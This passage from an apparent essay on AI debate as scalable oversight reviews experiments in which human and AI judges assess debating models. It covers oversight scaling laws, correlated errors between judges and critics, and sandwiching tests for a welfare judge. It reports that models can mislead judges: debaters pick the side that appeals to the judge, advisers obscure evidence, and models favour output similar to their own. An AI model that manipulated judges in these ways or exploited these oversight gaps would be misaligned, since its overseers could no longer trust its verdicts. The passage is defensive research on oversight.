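Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts, because training averages out the human judges' random mistakes but not their shared biases.

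The sketch could not be applied to a welfare judge without changes. It excludes questions that involve value judgments, partly on the expectation that people are less biased on technical ones. It also tolerates occasional errors, but a single error by a welfare judge may lead to a bad future that cannot be reversed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a finished system, whereas established industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a product's life.

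Still, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes something that could serve as a useful reference standard. They compare debate with a hypothetical process that follows up every argument and counterargument and asks people to judge each end point. That process closely resembles reflective endorsement by people who have heard every possible objection, and debate is supposed to give the same result with far less work.

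They also describe how that process could go wrong even with good judges. A debater can use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument. In a debate about the contented city, "satisfied" might mean in one part that people report being happy, and in another that they have what they would choose. If different people judge the two parts, nobody notices the change. Some forms of debate let the opponent ask about such definitions, but prover-estimator debate does not.

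### Trials with human judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges and tested more kinds of task. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering directly. These early results suggest that debate is better at revealing hidden facts than at making difficult ones easier to understand.

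Two later experiments tested people who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 to judge claims that experts had checked. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

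| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain in the newer experiment is larger but less certain. The people who saw a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may be a return to that level. They finished 9 points above the people with a single adviser, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in groups of fewer than a hundred. Rahman and colleagues found a smaller gain, but across 448 debates.

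Their experiment also shows that one persuasive adviser can lead people away from correct answers. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many such errors in an earlier experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that people may defer too readily to a system they believe knows more than they do.

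These comparisons probably make single advisers look worse than they are in everyday use, because an ordinary assistant would not be wrong half the time. They are more realistic for an optimized scenario, because a search may have selected the scenario for the same features that would mislead an adviser.

When Carro and colleagues counted only answers from people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the answers remained. A panel could therefore treat less confident verdicts as undecided, though a quarter of the confident answers in the study were still wrong.

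### Weaker AI judges and wider gaps

Carro and colleagues found that AI models are unreliable judges of debates, though they would be much cheaper than human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so the strongest judges were not much less capable than the debaters. These judges probably also knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little.

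Formats other than debate may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two AI systems work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judges but lowered it by 2.8% to 3.7% for stronger ones. The paper suggests that strong judges learn something from the conflict itself.

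In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured AI systems' skill at four oversight games with Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. When the overseen system is 400 points ahead of its overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success rates in all four games decline further as the overseen system grows stronger. The exact numbers depend on the games' rules, so they do not predict how well people could oversee a real AI, but they are a good reason not to assume that a method tested on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

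### Moral questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Irving and colleagues had warned that someone could believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they did not know whether arguments would persuade people to give up mistaken moral views.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They first asked four models for their own opinions, checking that each answer stayed the same when they reworded the question. The models then debated one another, each arguing both for and against its own opinion, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

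Debaters won more often when they argued for their previously stated beliefs. This is encouraging, since debate is supposed to favour honesty. But another model, which compared individual arguments without being told what the debaters believed, rated those that went against the debater's opinion as clearer and more relevant. Skill also mattered a great deal. The best debater, OpenAI's o3, won more than 70% of its debates, even though each side argued for both positions. And when debaters could choose a side and were given information about the judge's character, they often chose the side that would appeal to that judge.

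The judge usually gave the same verdict on a question no matter who was debating it, and this is the most important result for a reference standard. Agreement across repeated debates was 84.5% when both sides spoke at once and 85.9% when they took turns. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior opinions played a large part in this. The agreement could also mean that one side usually had the better case, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations without an answer key. The second speaker had a clear advantage when the debaters took turns.

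No humans judged these debates, and all the models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a human panel would respond. But it illustrates well that a stable verdict on a moral question proves little.

### Can assistance settle a question of value?

Whether AI help could give people a settled view of the consenting city is a matter of dispute.

According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), research on AI debate assumes that our true preferences are a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. On this view, someone who cannot decide about the consenting city hasn't finished working out what they prefer, and a debate could help them finish.

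The two systems could help panelists work out a view that fits the rest of what they believe by comparing the city to cases they feel sure about. For example, a critic might ask whether an adult should be allowed to sell themselves into slavery. Most panelists would be sure that the answer is no, and some would realize that they object to any choice that removes the ability to choose again. The defender might answer that people rightly make other irreversible choices, such as having children. People make comparisons like these without AI too, but an AI might find a revealing one much faster.

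The opposing view is that people's values contain no answer to some questions. If so, neither side has a lie to refute, and the main argument for debate no longer applies. Two honest systems can state only true facts, and the verdict can still depend on which facts come last. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of true evidence can influence a judge who has checked every point correctly. The debate could then create the opinion it was meant to discover, as the order of questions did in the 1948 survey about Communist reporters.

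As a partial answer, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. In a debate about where to go on holiday, for example, one side could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. In the consenting city, a debater could show that people's verdicts reverse when the same facts come in another order. The reward must not be too large, or debaters will claim ignorance about everything. Irving and colleagues also propose asking for the person's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still reverses that opinion near the end, the debate has not worked.

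No experiment has settled this dispute. The hopeful side is probably right about many questions that only look open, because people often haven't thought through what they already believe. But that doesn't mean every question has an answer, and a fluent argument can make people think an open question is settled. As with deliberating groups, a developer should treat the consenting city as undecided unless assisted verdicts stay the same when the debaters and the speaking order change.

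### Assistants that share the judge's errors

An assistant may also have the same blind spots as the judge it is helping to test. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that leading models preferred their own output to better human work. An assistant from the same family as the welfare judge might therefore defend the judge's ratings without good reason.

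Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad cities, and a critic notices the flaw in 90% of bad cities. If their errors were independent, only 0.1% of bad cities would get past both. But if the critic noticed 20% of the flaws that fooled the judge, 0.8% would get past both, and the critic would hardly help. A developer should therefore measure how often the critic catches the judge's known mistakes, because the critic's success rate on all bad cities can greatly overstate how much it helps.

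More copies of the same assistant will not solve this. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of AI judges discussed a debate before deciding. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. When copies of one model disagreed, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

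Using assistants from several companies is a sensible precaution, but if Goel and colleagues are right, it may become less effective as models improve. Human critics would add a more independent check, at least on descriptions short enough for them to read.

Shared errors make a critic's objections less unreliable than its finding that nothing is wrong, because a person can check an objection. If a critic quotes the sentence about newborns, a person can read it and decide what it means, whatever blind spots the critic has. A person has nothing to check when the critic finds no flaws, and so learns little unless the critic has found similar flaws before.

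### Testing the method on known answers

Developers can measure how often assistance works by testing it on cases where they know the answer and the panel does not. The researcher Ajeya Cotra called a version of this *sandwiching*, because the AI's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts who check the result.

For a welfare judge, the developer could write 100 cities with a planted flaw and a sound twin for each. Different panels would judge the cities with different kinds of help, and none of the assistants would know where the flaws are. The results might look like this:

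| Help | Flawed cities accepted | Sound twins accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Critic only | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Debate | 15 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

In this invented example, the critic catches the most flaws, but it mainly makes people suspicious, so they reject half of the good cities. Debate misses a few more flaws but does far better overall. Without the twins in the test, the critic would have wrongly appeared to be the better method.

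The test should include cities that the judge wrongly accepted, since a search will return those. It should also include cities with a flaw that their description doesn't reveal, like the drug in the concealed city. A good assistant reports that it cannot tell whether these cities are flawed, and one that confidently defends them is unsafe to rely on.

The developer can also vary the difficulty by making a flaw depend on two rules in one district, then five, ten, twenty and forty. If people using AI assistance find nearly all the flaws that involve two rules but only a third of those that involve twenty, their approval of a city with forty relevant rules is weak evidence that the city has no flaws.

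For questions of value, which have no known correct answers to check against, Irving and colleagues suggest starting from a known bias and checking whether debate reduces it. Half of the panelists could imagine moving to the consenting city, and the other half learning that they had always lived there. If 30% of the first group and 70% of the second approve of the city before a debate, and 45% and 50% do afterwards, the debate has removed most of the effect of the starting point. It may still have moved both groups towards the wrong answer.

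As in tests of attackers, finding planted flaws is weak evidence of the ability to find flaws that nobody has imagined. Buhl and colleagues similarly note that people who judge well in mathematics, where answers can be checked, may judge worse in fields where answers can't be checked.
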